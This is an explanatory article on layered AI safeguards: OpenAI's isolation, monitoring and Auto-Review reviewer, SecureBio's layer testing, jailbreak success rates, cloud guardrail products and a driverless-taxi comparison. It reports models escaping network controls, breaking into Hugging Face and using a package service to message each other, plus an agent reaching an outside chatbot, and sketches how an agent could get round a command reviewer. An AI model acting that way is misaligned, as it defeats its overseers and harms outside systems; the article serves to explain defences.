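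| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Public access | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

In the research stage, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment because the model hasn't finished its safety training. Isolation is practical at this stage because a model in training seldom needs the live internet. An employee's assistant is much less useful without access to source code and company messages, so in the second stage OpenAI gives up most of the isolation and depends more on the other layers.

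OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages, which they also used as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate.

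A second escape in September tested the layers after the first changes. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours.

Most of the delay therefore came after detection. OpenAI's central system, the Control Room, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but that helps little if the instruction takes two hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a rule that addresses this delay more directly. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff. The Control Room also fails closed, so these models stop producing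 output if it becomes unavailable.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and it added two independent barriers. A pause that long is at least tolerable in research, even if the alarm proves false, but a public service with many millions of users could hardly respond the same way.

Monitoring on this scale adds much more overhead than Anthropic's classifiers do. SecurityWeek describes a first stage that reads activations at every token and escalates anomalies for further automated checks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The two figures cover different jobs, since a weapons classifier looks for one kind of content, while these monitors must detect an agent misusing its tools in ways nobody has listed in advance.

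### A reviewer for a coding agent

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can change files and run commands, so checking its written replies would come too late to stop those actions. OpenAI generally requires its employees to use Codex with Auto-Review, a reviewer that judges potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

This placement means that a person doesn't have to confirm every command. If an agent ran 400 commands in a day, a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. If the reviewer sent back 2%, the person would have eight to consider and might give each some thought. However, a dangerous command that the reviewer classifies as harmless runs without the person seeing it.

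The refund gate in the earlier example applied a fixed rule to a delivery date, but most commands on a programmer's computer have no such rule. Auto-Review therefore has to interpret the situation, and it can make mistakes.

The reviewer also depends partly on the agent's cooperation. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder directly could write a small program that deletes it, then run that program as part of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats respect for Auto-Review as a property of the model and examines it alongside respect for warnings. The July incident is a good reason to test this, since those models found a route that the designers of the barriers hadn't considered. Internally, OpenAI therefore backs up the reviewer with monitoring, which looks particularly for agents that copy data out of the company or send confidential information to unapproved recipients.

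### When the service refuses and when the model does

A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether the model declined or an external classifier blocked the exchange. The difference matters because the two can fail separately.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards before its release. Some of the tests, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), used requests for help in evading screening. Every version with all production safeguards on refused these requests throughout the tests, but an early version of the model rarely refused them when the external classifiers were off.

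The model itself was refusing almost nothing, and the classifiers were stopping nearly everything alone. Testing only the finished service would have missed this, because the result would have been perfect. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI could fix the gap before release because someone had tested the layers one at a time. Outside customers usually can't do that, since providers don't let the public turn the classifiers off.

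The same problem affects published comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a system refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index uses five evaluations, one of which includes common jailbreak techniques.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, so a refusal by a provider's classifier counts toward the model's score. It runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This setup is a sensible way to represent an attacker, who can download an open model and leave out any guard. The resulting score is less informative for a company that plans to run an open model behind an output filter, because the filter isn't included in the test. A closed model with a high score might not refuse without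 its provider's classifier, as the SecureBio case illustrates.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but some attackers keep trying, which is one reason OpenAI also investigates whole accounts.

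### Checks that a cloud customer assembles

The shop with the refund assistant has no influence over its provider's weapons classifiers. It can choose its own checks from a cloud platform, and these differ in how much of the work they do. The table describes three companies' products as they stood in 2025:

| Product | What it reads | When it runs | What the customer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
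| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Prompts and replies, plus a source text for its grounding check | Before and after the model, or on request | Forbidden topics, thresholds and source texts |
| OpenAI Moderation API | Any text or image the customer sends | Whenever the customer's software calls it | The decision about what to do with the scores |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | User input, final output and tool calls | Beside or before the agent, around its tools and at the end | The checks themselves and the response to a failure |
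| Google Vertex AI safety filters | Prompts and replies | During each request | Thresholds for several categories of harm |

Of the four products, only Amazon's comes with a ready-made check against a source text. The shop could give it the returns terms and have it flag the claim about 60 days. The other products can help with that error only if the shop adds its own check. One of them, the Moderation API, only returns a score for each category of harmful content, so the shop's software has to use the scores to block a reply.

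By default, the Agents SDK ran its input check at the same time as the agent, which saved the user a delay. If the input failed the check, the SDK cancelled the agent, but by then the shop's agent might already have paid a refund. Developers could instead make the agent wait for the check. For streamed replies, Amazon similarly let developers either hold back each piece of text until it passed the check or show it immediately while the check ran in the background.

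All four leave the shop to enforce its own rules. A provider can train one weapons classifier for all its customers because they all want to block the same thing, but it can't know who is allowed to receive an address or when order 7312 arrived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, notes in its survey of safeguards that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build on its members' models.

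Artificial Analysis has tested guard models and moderation services on three public datasets. It reports the share of unsafe content caught separately from the share of safe content allowed. Customers can use these results for a first comparison.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own examples, is another reason to keep a check outside the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them was already in commercial production. Ansari warns that fine-tuning can remove protections built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. A shop that trained its assistant on old customer emails might unintentionally weaken the assistant's refusals. An external filter would still check every reply, but its threshold might need adjusting because the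 retrained model will make different mistakes.

A state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself can switch these controls off, and Ansari judges none of them adequate against such an operator.

### A driverless taxi

A driverless car usually depends most on perceiving the road correctly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its checks in a 2021 safety report. The main driving software combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners. A separate collision-avoidance system monitors the road ahead and behind, and it can slow or stop the car if the main software fails to detect or react to an obstacle. A second computer runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main computer fails.

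The collision-avoidance system has the same role as the backup in a Simplex architecture, but it must also perceive the road for itself. Waymo describes it only qualitatively and doesn't report how often the main and backup systems miss the same object, so the description doesn't show how much the second system adds.

Waymo also limits its cars to an operational design domain, which sets limits on location and weather. If conditions change so much that a car can no longer drive safely, it is supposed to stop somewhere safe.

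The closest equivalent to forbidden content in driving is an illegal manoeuvre, such as running a red light. A traffic rule can prohibit this in advance, but the car still has to recognise the colour of the light to apply the rule. Anthropic's classifier runs only after a first system flags something suspicious, but a car keeps moving while it waits for a second check, so its second system has to run all the time.
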